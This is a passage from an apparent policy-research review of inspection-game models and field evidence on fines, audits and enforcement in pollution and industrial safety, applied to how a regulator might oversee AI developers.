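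Fines also reduce violations when each additional inspection costs more than the one before. At equilibrium, the last inspection must cost as much as it is expected to bring in, which is r times the violation rate. Suppose the last inspection in the running example costs 4y, where y is the inspection rate, so that it costs 2 at a rate of 50%, as before. With a fine of 8, violations are still 40%. A fine of 16 lowers the inspection rate to 25%, where the last inspection costs 1, and violations fall to 20%. Tsebelis's result that fines leave violations unchanged therefore depends on every inspection costing the same. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector also keeps the fines, which lowers violations further.

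The long-run violation rate did not change when the inspector could also plan ahead, taking into account how inspections today affect violations later. This follows from the model's chosen payoffs. At the equilibrium inspection rate, the fines the inspector expects to collect exactly cancel its expected losses from violations, so it has no reason to care how many violations there are.

A regulator that loses more from violations than it earns by catching them would behave differently. In the example with rising costs and a fine of 8, each violation might also cost the regulator 3, whether or not it is detected. A short-sighted regulator would still allow 40% of developers to violate the rules, because inspecting today cannot undo today's violations. If the regulator plans ahead and discounts the future by 10% per unit of time, the method of Kolokoltsov and colleagues gives a long-run violation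 rate of about 5%.

This is consistent with Andreozzi's finding that a patient inspector does as well as one who can commit to an inspection rate. But Andreozzi warned in an earlier working paper that a patient inspector might tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one. In the example, this happens if the reward for a catch rises above 6, the same threshold as for an inspector who moves first.

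Kolokoltsov and colleagues find that cycles return, even with a forward-looking inspector, if each additional inspection costs less than the last rather than more. The inspector hardly enforces the rules when violations are rare and cracks down when they are common. An AI regulator could face either kind of cost. Building its first testing team may be the most expensive step, which would make later inspections cheaper, but a shortage of qualified auditors would eventually make them more expensive.

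### A handful of developers that plan and watch each other

With only five leading AI developers, the violation rate can only be a multiple of 20%, so it cannot follow a smooth loop with a low point of 7%. According to Kolokoltsov (2021), in *Inspection—Corruption Game of Illegal Logging and Other Violations*, when one large player faces N small imitators and the payoffs change smoothly enough, the resting points of the equations are approximate equilibria of the finite game, with an error of order 1/N. That is reassuring for 1,000 firms, but it guarantees very little for five. A leading developer is also not small in the sense the model requires, because one company's violation could change the regulator's policy towards all of them.

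The takeover results do not hold in this setting. A company that plans ahead can start violating a rule that all its rivals obey, even with no example to copy. Veller and Hayward's method excludes players who work out their best response to others' behaviour, because such players can bring back a strategy that has disappeared. The permanent success of very large or very small fines therefore does not carry over to leading AI developers, and neither does the result that developers violate the rules half of the time.

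The regular loops probably do not persist either. A developer that could foresee a drop in inspections would start committing violations before it saw its rivals profit from them. Developers that watch each other closely might also all change their behavior at once in response to the same enforcement case. Violations could still come in waves, but the replicator equations would not predict the size or timing of those waves.

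The effect of rising inspection costs is more robust because it follows from the payoffs, not from copying. If developers and the regulator reach the mixed equilibrium, a larger fine reduces violations regardless of how they got there. With so few companies, though, there is little reason to expect them to settle at the exact frequencies that leave the regulator indifferent.

Deterrence depends least on the learning rule when the regulator commits to its inspection policy in advance. An inspection rate above g/p makes a violation unprofitable on average for each developer, whether it imitates or plans, and however many rivals it has. When developers plan ahead, the timing of inspections also matters. *Recursive inspection games* models an inspector with a limited number of inspections and an inspectee who can see how many remain. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspectee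 obeys the law for as long as inspections remain. A regulator loses this deterrent if it lets companies know that it has spent its audit budget for the year.

Predictable inspections sometimes work better than random ones. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a regulator and a firm that both plan ahead, where the firm's efforts affect how often it slips out of compliance. Compliance is highest when the regulator inspects at regular, predictable times and suspends inspections while the firm is reporting its own non-compliance. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) finds that periodic inspections are best if an agent's work mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones if it mainly delays a breakdown. Much safety work at AI companies is meant to prevent breakdowns, which favours random inspections. But the agent in that model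 loses the job as soon as an inspection reveals shirking, and few governments would shut down a leading AI company over one failed inspection.

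## Pollution and industrial-safety models: fixed fines, rising fines and third parties

Researchers who model pollution and industrial safety usually treat endless cycles of violation and inspection as a fault to remove. They most often replace the static penalty, a fixed fine, with a dynamic penalty, which rises with the share of firms breaking the rule. Others add the public, the media or a higher level of government to the model. *An Evolutionary Game Model for Industrial Pollution Management under Two Punishment Mechanisms* (Wang and Shi, 2019) compares the two kinds of fine in a model small enough to work through completely.

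### A fixed fine that the regulator keeps

In this model, firms make either a strong or a weak effort to cut emissions, and local governments supervise either strictly or loosely. A strong effort costs a firm 3 and a weak one, which violates the rule, costs 1. A weak effort also brings the firm a benefit of 1.5, so before any fine the firm gains 3.5 by choosing it over a strong one. Strict supervision costs a government 2, and loose supervision costs 1. A firm that violates the rule under strict supervision pays the government a fine of 4.

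Let v again be the share of firms that violate the rule and y the share of governments that supervise strictly. (The paper uses p for the share of firms that comply and q for the share of governments that supervise, although its text defines them the other way round.) The equations are:

dv/dt = v(1 − v)(3.5 − 4y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4v − 1)

The two rates circle an equilibrium at which 75% of firms comply and 87.5% of governments supervise strictly. One of Wang and Shi's simulations starts with 20% of firms complying and 80% of governments supervising. From there, under the model's equations, compliance rises from about 19% to more than 99% and then falls back.

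The fine of 4 appears in both equations because the government keeps the money. A larger fine therefore raises compliance here, whereas it left violations unchanged in Tsebelis's game. At equilibrium, the violation rate is 1 divided by the fine, so doubling the fine from 4 to 8 halves violations from 25% to 12.5%. It also halves strict supervision, from 87.5% to about 44%.

Fines are also the government's only reason to supervise strictly, because its payoffs include no harm from pollution. If the national treasury took the fines and nothing else changed, strict supervision would cost 1 more than loose supervision and earn nothing. Strict supervision would die out and every firm would pollute, however large the fine.

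The fine now funds supervision as well as deterring firms, so it has to exceed both the extra cost of strict supervision to a government (1) and a firm's gain from a violation (3.5). If the fine is between 1 and 3.5, governments collect it but all firms continue to pollute.

### A fine that rises with violations

Under the dynamic penalty, the fine equals the violation rate times a maximum, M. If M is 16 and a quarter of firms violate the rule, a firm caught doing so pays 4. The equations become:

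dv/dt = v(1 − v)(3.5 − Mvy)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(Mv² − 1)

This change stops the loops because the fine rises with violations, so violating becomes less profitable before any government has changed its behaviour. Under a fixed fine, violating becomes less profitable only once more governments supervise strictly, and by then violations have overshot.

Wang and Shi simulated maximum fines of 6 and 100, and both rates settled. Their stability analysis nevertheless classifies the mixed equilibrium as a point that paths circle, because it holds the fine constant when testing a small disturbance. The system settles because the fine changes, and if the test includes that change, disturbances shrink, as they do in the simulations.

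The paper gives no formula for the levels at which behaviour settles, but they can be derived from its equations. Setting both brackets to zero gives a violation rate of 1/√M and a supervision rate of 3.5/√M. Since the supervision rate cannot exceed 100%, this holds only if M is above 12.25. If M is between 3.5 and 12.25, every government supervises strictly and violations settle at 3.5/M. The table compares these rates with those under fixed fines, which are averages over a loop.

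| Fine | Compliance rate | Strict supervision | Fine a violator pays | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 75% | 87.5% | 4 | Circles |
| Fixed at 6 | 83% | 58% | 6 | Circles |
| Fixed at 10 | 90% | 35% | 10 | Circles |
| Rising, maximum 6 | 42% | 100% | 3.5 | Settles |
| Rising, maximum 16 | 75% | 87.5% | 4 | Settles |
| Rising, maximum 100 | 90% | 35% | 10 | Settles |

Wang and Shi conclude that the dynamic penalty controls pollution better, but the calculation supports only the narrower claim that a rising fine makes behaviour steady. It raises compliance only if its maximum is much higher than the fixed fine it replaces. With a maximum of 6, compliance is 42%, compared with an average of 75% under the original fixed fine of 4. A maximum of 100 achieves 90%, but so does a fixed fine of 10 with the same amount of supervision. In this example, the maximum has to be the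 square of the fixed fine to produce the same average compliance.

If a single period of widespread violations could do lasting damage, a constant compliance rate of 75% is still preferable to one that sometimes falls to 19%. But a rising fine also shrinks towards zero as compliance approaches 100%, so the last few violators pay almost nothing and full compliance is never stable. The simulations do not show this weakness. If governments had to supervise strictly at all times, a fixed fine of 4 would stop every violation, while a rising fine with a maximum of 100 would leave 3.5% of firms in violation.

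This weakness would be worse in an industry with few firms. If only one of five AI developers violated a rule, the violation rate would be 20%, so a maximum fine of 16 would be reduced to 3.2, less than the 3.5 the developer gained. The first developer to break the rule would pay the least. Its fine would also depend on what its rivals did, which a court might consider unfair.

### Who receives the fine

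The rising fine and the regulator's revenue have different effects in this model. If the treasury takes the fines, and catching a violator is worth a constant 4 to the government because it avoids harm and blame, the second equation goes back to dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4v − 1), whatever the fine. Under any fixed fine above 3.5, compliance averages 75%. Under a rising fine with a maximum above 14, it settles at 75%, and below that maximum it settles lower. The rising fine still removes the loops, but it can no longer raise compliance above 75%, because that improvement came from letting the regulator keep the fines.

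Many models give the fine to whoever carries out the inspection. Examples include *Evolutionary game analysis of environmental pollution control under the government regulation* (Zhou, Wang and Tang, 2022), *An evolutionary game study on the collaborative governance of environmental pollution* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Incentive-compatible mechanism for manufacturing carbon emission supervision under carbon control policies* (Liang, Lv and Zhao, 2024). When such a model predicts that larger fines reduce violations, the prediction would not carry over to an AI regulator that hands its fines to the treasury. The prediction is also not a good reason to let the regulator keep the fines, since an agency funded by fines has less to gain from preventing violations.

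### Industrial-safety models and system dynamics

Researchers on workplace safety often build these games with system dynamics, a method that represents a system as quantities that accumulate and flows that change them. Here the quantities are the shares of players using each strategy, and the replicator equations set the flows. The software makes it easy to add players and feedback, but it solves the same kind of equations and adds no evidence about how firms behave.

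*Developing a Dynamic Supervision Mechanism to Improve Construction Safety Investment Supervision Efficiency* finds that a fixed penalty produces regular swings in how much contractors spend on safety. The paper compares these swings with supervision in China. After frequent accidents, the government inspects building sites more often and punishes severely, and contractors spend more. As safety improves, the government relaxes and spending falls again. This description is plausible, but the resemblance does little to support the imitation equations, because officials would probably crack down after a series of accidents even if they never copied each other.

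Many of these papers recommend adjustable incentives. Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *Stability of the Evolutionary Game System and Control Strategies of Behavior Instability*, found that flexible rewards and penalties greatly reduced swings in a model of coal-mine supervision. *Modeling and simulation of railway safety management with public supervision* has four players: a safety regulator, a railway company in Nanchang, local firms that support it, and the public. In its analysis, no fixed set of rewards and fines could minimise the regulator's effort while maximising safety and public supervision.

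However, a system can settle while many firms still operate unsafely. *Analysis of Managing Safety in Small Enterprises* models the government, small firms and employees who can report unsafe production. Under a dynamic penalty, the system settles where the government doesn't inspect, employees report violations and only half of the firms operate safely. The paper acknowledges that this is not the best outcome. In Wang and Shi's model with a maximum fine of 6, the swings also end but most firms still break the rule.

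### Reports from the public

Public reports can replace some government inspections. In Zhou and colleagues' model, a firm that exceeds its pollution limit pays a fine if the government supervises strictly or if the public reports the firm. If each happens independently half the time, the chance of a fine is 75%.

The paper's equation for firms does not match its payoff table. The chance of a fine should be y + (1 − y)z, where y is the probability of public reporting and z is the probability of strict supervision, but the paper prints y(1 − y)z. The printed expression gives a 12.5% chance of a fine in the example, and zero if the public reports every violation. The paper's formula for the probability of compliance is unreliable because it derives from this expression.

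In Zhou and colleagues' model, the local government rewards people who report violations, but only when it is supervising strictly. A higher reward encourages the public to report but makes strict supervision more expensive, and they find that it reduces the government's willingness to supervise. A higher level of government also penalises the local government when the public reports a violation that it ignored. A whistleblower scheme for AI companies could avoid discouraging supervision by paying rewards from a budget that the regulator doesn't control.

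Adding a third party can also make fines look ineffective. *How to optimize dust pollution control in opencast coal mines* tested fines of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for mining companies. Larger fines made the system reach its final state sooner but barely changed that state, and the paper concludes that fines are not an effective way to control dust. In this model, however, public supervision means that central inspectors always discover and punish violations. That punishment already deters the companies, so an additional fine adds little deterrence.

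### Watchdogs with a guaranteed income

Hu and colleagues studied regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. The players in their model are firms, local governments, the central government and the media. Local governments benefit from the income of polluting firms and can enforce the rules actively or passively. A passive local government spends half as much on enforcement and imposes half the fine. With the paper's initial numbers, firms end up polluting, local governments are passive, the central government doesn't inspect and the media expose nothing.

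In the simulations, local fines of up to 15 had no effect, fines between 15 and 30 produced cycles, and fines of 30 or more made every firm control its pollution. The payoffs explain both thresholds. After tax, a firm earns 15.6 if it pollutes and 1.9 if it doesn't, so penalties have to exceed 13.7 to deter it. A passive local government imposes only half of the fine, so the full fine has to exceed 27.4. The lower threshold is the point at which active enforcement pays for the local government. Active enforcement brings in the other half of the fine but costs 5 more and loses 2.7 in economic benefits, so the fine has to exceed 15.4. This lower threshold would not exist in the same form if the local government did not keep the fines.

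Hu and colleagues also conclude that media supervision works better than central inspection. The main reason is the difference in their payoffs. An inspection costs the central government 8, and it recovers this money only by fining violators. The economic and environmental terms in its payoff don't affect its choice, because they are the same whether or not it inspects. It therefore stops inspecting when firms comply, and the cycles continue. The media receive public funding for their supervision even when there is nothing to expose. In the successful simulation, this funding is 10 and their costs are 8, so they never stop. The simulation also raises a polluting firm's expected loss of reputation to 14.4, just above the 13.7 needed to deter it.

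The comparison is therefore between a watchdog with a guaranteed income and one whose income depends on finding violations. It does not show that journalists detect violations better than government inspectors. For AI, it supports stable funding for independent testers more than reliance on the press.

In the model of Liang and colleagues, the regulator has a guaranteed income. Manufacturers save 20 by breaking the rules on carbon emissions, but the fine is only 18 with the paper's initial numbers, so punishment alone cannot work. Liang and colleagues conclude more generally that punishment without subsidies fails at any level. However, they also test subsidies with a higher penalty setting, which raises the fine to 31.5. With that fine and no subsidies, the equations would produce loops with average compliance of about 23%, which is poor but not zero.

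The proposed solution is an industry-wide fund. Under strict supervision, each manufacturer pays in 45 and receives a subsidy of 19.6 if it complies. The supervisory department keeps the remaining 25.4 for each complying manufacturer, just 0.4 more than the extra 25 that strict supervision costs it. It therefore has a reason to remain strict even when every manufacturer complies, and the system settles at full compliance. If the contribution falls to 40, the department no longer recovers the extra cost, and the loops return.

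Apart from the subsidy, this arrangement resembles an inspection fee. An AI regulator could charge developers for audits whether or not it found violations, so it would still have money for audits after compliance improved. But the model assumes the department receives the money only if it is strict. A real agency might collect the fees and still inspect carelessly, so someone would have to check its work.

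### Governments that inspect governments

Models of China's environmental policy often give this task to the central government. *A system dynamics model integrated evolutionary game theory and hybrid appraisal mechanisms* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has only two players, the central government and local governments. Enforcing environmental rules costs a local government 2. Supervision costs the central government 1, and it collects a penalty of 3 from any local government it catches not enforcing the rules. This is the inspection game again, with local governments in place of firms. The local governments' enforcement rate and the central government's supervision rate both circle around 67%.

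Adding a higher level of government therefore moves the problem of motivating inspectors up one level, where nobody remains to penalise the central government. Shi and colleagues try to address this with two schemes. The first gives both levels a bonus when one supervises and the other enforces. The second gives the central government a loss, representing harm to society, when it fails to supervise a local government that isn't enforcing the rules. With the initial numbers, the second scheme raises what the central government gains by supervising such a local government from 3 to 6. This cuts the share of local governments that do not enforce from a third to a sixth, but it doesn't stop the loops. The first scheme has a steadying effect because its bonus for each act of supervision shrinks as supervision becomes more common.

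The paper reports that combining the schemes increased enforcement "from 0.2 to 0.167", which is a decrease. The 0.2 was the simulation's starting value, not the result of the basic model. The paper's printed equations give an enforcement rate of about 88% under the combined schemes. The error is probably in the reported result, because the same equations reproduce the paper's figure of 86% for a stronger version of the first scheme alone. The paper may have reported the wrong share, since 0.167 is the share of local governments that would not enforce under the second scheme alone.

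The simulation method can also distort the results. The software advances in straight-line steps of a quarter of a month, so when the true path is a closed loop, each step ends slightly outside it. With these settings, a small disturbance in the basic model would grow about fifteenfold over 50 simulated months, although under the equations it would stay the same size. A modeller could mistake this growth for an effect of the policy.

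### Where the numbers come from

None of the five models in the table below bases all its numbers on measurements, and none of the papers tests a numerical prediction against data on violations.

| Model | Source of the numbers | Support offered for the results |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Shi | Assumed | Simulations of the equations |
| Hu and colleagues | Earlier papers and China's environmental tax law | Simulations of the equations |
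| Liang and colleagues | A cost of about 60 yuan per tonne of CO₂ and rough ratios from earlier research, with the rest assumed or adapted from other models | Simulations, and agreement with earlier arguments about punishment |
| Zhang and colleagues | Assumed, within limits set by the equations | Simulations, described as validation |
| Shi and colleagues | Hypothetical values | Simulations, and a "qualitative validation" against published research |

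The fourth model shows how assumed payoffs can determine the result. *Central environmental protection inspection and carbon emission reduction* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2024) models manufacturers, local governments and the central government. Before any fine or subsidy, a manufacturer makes 7 from low-carbon production (earnings of 8 minus a cost of 1) and 3 from high-carbon production (5 minus 2). In the model, regulating also costs local governments less than not regulating, and thorough inspections cost the central government less than superficial ones. These payoffs ensure that all three players end up cooperating.

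Zhang and colleagues say they use simulations to "validate" the path and the stable state. They report that the system settles in 60% of the original time if the players' initial willingness to cooperate rises from 20% to 50%, and in 30% of the time if it rises to 80%. These percentages depend on the assumed payoffs and are not measurements of how quickly real manufacturers would change.

Two other papers use even stronger words, although their simulations only check the algebra. The abstract of *Research on decision making behavior evolution of government coal mine enterprises* describes its conclusions as "proved" by mathematical analysis and simulation together. Zhou and colleagues write that the agreement between their simulations and their mathematics proves their conclusions reliable.

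Shi and colleagues are more candid, stating that they lack validation data and plan to calibrate the model later with records of spending and penalties. For now, they compare its behaviour with published findings, such as campaigns of strict enforcement followed by relaxation, and higher compliance in provinces that face stricter central assessments. This is a better test than comparing a model with itself, but it is easy to pass. Almost any model in which inspectors respond to violations with a delay could produce the first pattern, and any model in which assessment carries rewards or penalties could produce the second.

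Broader sensitivity analysis could reveal more, even without new data. Most of these papers change one or two numbers at a time and report whether the system still settles, which is too little when small changes can alter the outcome. In Liang and colleagues' model, lowering the industry's contribution from 45 to 40 replaces full compliance with endless cycles, and a small rise in the cost of strict supervision would do the same. The costs should be measured before anyone recommends a policy that works only within such a narrow range.

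A firm's gain from a hidden violation is hard to measure, but laws and budgets usually show who receives the fines and whether the inspector's funding depends on them. A modeller could establish these two facts for a particular AI regulator before collecting any data on developers. In the models above, these facts often determine whether a larger fine reduces violations at all.

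## What field studies show about inspections and fines

In the experiments described so far, volunteers played the roles of firms and inspectors for small sums. Behaviour in such games can be a poor guide to behaviour outside them. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies that use games to study cooperation on climate change, 92 of which had only students as players. Two of the studies compared players' choices with their donations of carbon credits in a separate task, and cooperation in the game did not seem to predict the donations well. Studies of pollution and workplace safety offer more direct evidence, because regulators in those fields have inspected and fined real firms for decades.

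### Do inspections and fines deter?

Regulators tend to inspect firms they already suspect, so inspected firms may look worse than uninspected ones even if every inspection improves the firm. Researchers therefore track how firms change after an inspection or a fine, or persuade a regulator to choose some of the firms it inspects at random.

*The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed the evidence on pollution and concluded that enforcement reduces emissions as well as violations. An earlier review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), found strong support for two effects. A firm improves after the regulator inspects or penalises it (specific deterrence), and other firms improve too (general deterrence). Both effects support Becker's claim that firms respond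 to the threat of punishment, but they do not refute Tsebelis, whose game also predicts that violations fall at first when a fine rises.

Models in which firms only copy each other have trouble explaining general deterrence. Under Schlag's rule, a violator that sees another violator pay a fine keeps violating, because it has not seen any other behaviour to copy. Shimshack attributes general deterrence to the regulator's reputation, which suggests that firms revise their estimate of the risk. Less conclusive evidence suggests that the reputation effect fades over time. If so, firms resemble the learners who gradually forget old results, whose behaviour settles instead of cycling.

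Shimshack also reports that enforcement can cut emissions in industries where most firms already comply. A likely reason is that emissions vary by chance, so a careful firm keeps a margin below the limit. An AI developer that cannot predict exactly how its system will score on a regulator's test might also leave itself a margin. A model in which firms can only comply or violate would leave out this benefit.

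*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test of extra inspections. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants and assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The inspection game can be consistent with this result. With a gain of 4 and a fine of 8, doubling inspections from 20% to 40% does not deter violations, because a violator still pays only 3.2 on average, less than the gain. Doubling them from 30% to 60% would stop every violation, because the average fine would rise to 4.8. But the game treats all violators alike, whereas the regulator in Gujarat reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an extra inspection posed little threat to most plants. The random visits also found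 fewer plants far above the limit than the visits the regulator chose itself.

Duflo and colleagues then estimated a model of how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. Half of the plants received less than one discretionary inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, discretionary inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio depends on the model as well as the experiment, but it suggests that an AI regulator may prevent fewer violations if it spreads its audits evenly. Random audits are still useful for measuring how common violations are among firms that nobody suspects.

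Random inspections can also work well. California's safety agency chose some workplaces at random for inspection, and David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found in 2012 that injuries at those workplaces fell by about 9% compared with similar ones. Part of the effect may come from inspectors pointing out hazards that managers had missed. The inspection game leaves out this kind of help. Knowing the rules seems to matter too. Shimshack cites a survey in which Danish livestock farmers who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28% higher than those who did not.

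### Paying auditors differently

The same regulator in Gujarat also relied on private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. An auditor had to visit each plant three times a year and measure its pollution. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for this, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants for two years. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least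 accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The table gives the share of readings for airborne particles that fell just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Plants that chose their auditor** | 73% | 19% |
| **Plants under the new arrangement** | 39% | 14% |

Among plants that chose their own auditor, the auditors reported that 93% met the particle limit, while the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme.

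These figures give a rough estimate of the detection probability, the chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists. Under the old system, 44.3% of the re-checked readings were above the limit, but auditors reported only 15.5% as above it. If auditors never reported a violation that didn't exist, they detected about 35% of the real ones. Under the new system, the figures were 38.5% and 33.1%, which gives a detection probability of about 86%. In the running example, a firm gains 4 by violating. If every firm is audited in each period and the fine for a detected violation is 8, a violating firm would pay an average fine of 2.8 at the old system's detection probability and 6.9 at the new system's.

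With those payoffs, the model predicts that every plant will switch from violating to complying, but average pollution actually fell by only 0.21 standard deviations. Most of that drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of re-checked readings within the limit rose by only about 6 percentage points, which is weak evidence of any change, so counting compliant plants would have missed most of the benefit.

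Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other; for example, higher pay achieves little without re-checks, because a plant could still buy a favourable report. This supports the earlier case for funding inspectors independently and checking their work.

The same conflict of interest arises when AI developers choose and pay their own outside evaluators. Re-checks would be harder to arrange for AI than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet. A second team checking an AI audit would need access to the same version of the system, and the two teams would have to agree on what counts as a failure.

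### Harrington's puzzle

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that most firms seemed to comply with American pollution rules most of the time, although regulators rarely fined violators and the fines were small. This was puzzling because, by Becker's calculation, many of these firms would have been better off breaking the rules.

EPA fines were still small in fiscal year 2011. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), the agency carried out 19,000 inspections that year and companies paid $168 million in fines, or about $8,800 per inspection. Enforcement also required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than 100 times what they paid in fines.

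Harrington answered that regulators target past violators. Suppose a firm gains 4 in each period it violates the rules, and regulators keep an ordinary list and a watch list. They inspect 30% of the firms on the ordinary list and move any violator they find to the watch list without a fine. They inspect 40% of the firms on the watch list and fine violators 8. A firm that complies while on the watch list has a 10% chance per period of returning to the ordinary list.

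A violator on the watch list pays 3.2 in fines on average, so a firm that looks only one period ahead keeps violating and earns 0.8 per period. A patient firm can do better by complying while it is on the watch list and violating while it is on the ordinary one. In the long run it spends a quarter of its time on the ordinary list, where it earns 4 per period, and the rest on the watch list, where it earns nothing, for an average of 1. Compliance is then 75%, and nobody pays a fine. Regulators inspect 37.5% of firms on average. If they spread those inspections evenly, every firm would break the rules, because a violator would pay 3 on average and gain 4.

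As in the repeated game between an employer and an employee, the firm complies because it has something to lose. But this scheme can explain only part of the puzzle, because compliance cannot exceed the average fine on the watch list divided by the gain from violating. That ratio is 80% here. If the average fine were a tenth of the gain, compliance could not exceed 10%. Targeting can therefore produce high compliance with moderate fines, but with tiny fines, high compliance would require some other disadvantage to being on the list.

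Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated such costs for American plants. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA classes serious or repeat offenders as "high priority violators", which brings more inspections and larger fines. A Texas oil refinery became a high priority violator in 2011 after a leak. The next year, its fine for a minor release was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery left the status in 2013 after investing in better equipment.

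The data cover seven years and more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of individual plants. The researchers estimated the costs of investment, inspections, fines and status that best explained when plants invested in cleaner equipment. Using the simpler of two models in a 2019 draft, Blundell and colleagues estimated that an investment cost a plant as much as a fine of $480,000, and that high priority status cost as much as a fine of $10,900 every quarter, on top of any actual fines. They suggest that the status may damage a plant's reputation and its relations with neighbours.

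They then simulated a system in which fines do not escalate. If total fines stayed the same, damage from pollution would rise by 164%. Keeping the damage constant would require fines to rise by 519%. Making fines escalate more steeply than they already did would have had little effect. The simulation supports Harrington's view that targeting makes fines more effective. It cannot show whether inspectors would relax if fines rose, because the model bases the regulator's behaviour on past records or an imposed rule and does not estimate what regulators want.

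Some of the high compliance in Harrington's puzzle may also not be real. The auditors in Gujarat reported high compliance with the particle limit when most plants exceeded it. In the United States, many air-quality monitors run only one day in six. Eric Zou used satellite data to show in 2021 that the air near these monitors was dirtier on the days when they were off. An AI regulator that tests systems on a schedule the developers know risks overestimating compliance in the same way.

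Firms comply partly for reasons other than inspections and fines. Alm and Shimshack, in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, conclude that inspections and sanctions have important effects but cannot account for all environmental behaviour. Shimshack's 2007 review describes pressure from local communities and investors, as well as managers' own attitudes. If these other motives are strong, a model that bases the cost of compliance on engineering estimates will predict too many violations.

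### Do inspectors relax, and does compliance cycle?

Tsebelis predicts that inspectors go where they expect violations, and that they inspect less when a larger fine has reduced violations. The field evidence supports the first prediction. The regulator in Gujarat concentrated its visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, and American regulators inspect high-priority violators far more often than compliant plants.

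The evolutionary models leave out this targeting and use one inspection rate for all firms, so a firm that starts to violate is no more likely than its rivals to be inspected. In Gujarat and the United States, inspectors visit firms with bad records more often, which means a violation costs a firm more than the average inspection rate implies. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, a regulator would know each one's record, and the field pattern is probably a better guide than the models.

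The second part needs a different kind of study, because the Gujarat experiments changed inspections and audits but not fines, and the simulations of American enforcement do not model how regulators' own goals shape their responses. Kang and Silveira's *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* is a better starting point because it also estimates the regulator's payoffs. It studies the enforcement of water-pollution rules in California, where regulators have the discretion to punish similar violations differently.

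Evidence for cycles is also indirect. The Texas refinery's history of violations, closer scrutiny, investment and then less scrutiny looks like one turn of a cycle, but the EPA's rules would produce this pattern at a single plant even if no firm or official ever copied another. A fading reputation effect, a change of government or a well-publicised accident could each produce waves of violations across an industry.

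Large investments probably make cycles slower and smaller than the replicator equations predict. A plant that has already paid for cleaner equipment may gain little by going back to polluting when inspectors stop coming. Some AI safety measures, such as secure facilities for storing a model, require similar investments. But a developer can skip the safety tests on its next release as soon as it believes that nobody will check, so compliance with testing rules may swing more than compliance with equipment rules.

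### Fitting a game to data

Blundell and colleagues fitted a model to the decisions of individual plants. Researchers with less detailed data can still ask which of several games best explains a historical trend. Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss did this for global carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2022 in *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene*, a June 2026 preprint. The players in their games are two large blocs of emitters, not regulators and firms, but the method could apply to inspections.

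Each bloc either cooperates or defects, and emissions are proportional to the total amount of defection. The type of game depends on "greed", the extra payoff from defecting while the other bloc cooperates, and "fear", the loss from cooperating while the other defects. If both are positive, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting is always the better choice. If only fear is positive, it is a Stag Hunt, in which each bloc would cooperate if it trusted the other to do so. If only greed is positive, it is Chicken, in which each bloc would rather cooperate alone than have both defect. If neither is positive, it is Harmony, in which cooperating is always the better choice. A fifth version is a Prisoner's Dilemma with greed and fear equal. Running each version with identical and with differing blocs gives the ten configurations.

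The blocs learn by a version of the replicator equation. For each configuration, the researchers started with a wide range of possible payoffs and learning speeds and computed which values could reproduce the 173 annual emissions figures. They then scored each configuration on how well it predicted a single year from all the others, with higher scores for better predictions.

| Game | Identical blocs | Differing blocs |
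|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 151.6 | 158.5 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma, greed equal to fear** | 150.7 | 155.9 |
| **Stag Hunt** | −45.4 | 76.6 |
| **Harmony** | −268.2 | −268.5 |
| **Chicken** | 151.7 | No single solution |

Banihashemi and colleagues conclude that climate change is more likely to be a problem of free-riding than of failed coordination, but they also report weaknesses in the fit. With differing blocs, Chicken had two separate solutions, which scored 159.3 and 199.2. The researchers left both out of the main ranking because they had already used the data to narrow the range of values for these solutions, which inflates the scores. With identical blocs, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma fit equally well, so the data do not show which of the two games the blocs are playing.

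The payoffs are also uncertain. In the best Prisoner's Dilemma, the main emitter's greed has a central estimate of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the plausible range runs from 0.07 to 0.87. Reporting only the central estimate would hide how weakly the data constrain this value.

A deeper problem is that the model treats low emissions as cooperation. Emissions were low in 1850 because the world had little industry, but the best-fitting model starts with defection at only 0.2% in one bloc and 1.6% in the other. In a Stag Hunt, cooperation this widespread normally persists, and in Harmony cooperation always grows. Both games would make emissions fall from such a start, so the assumption largely rules them out. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to count the years before anyone built dangerous systems as years of high compliance.

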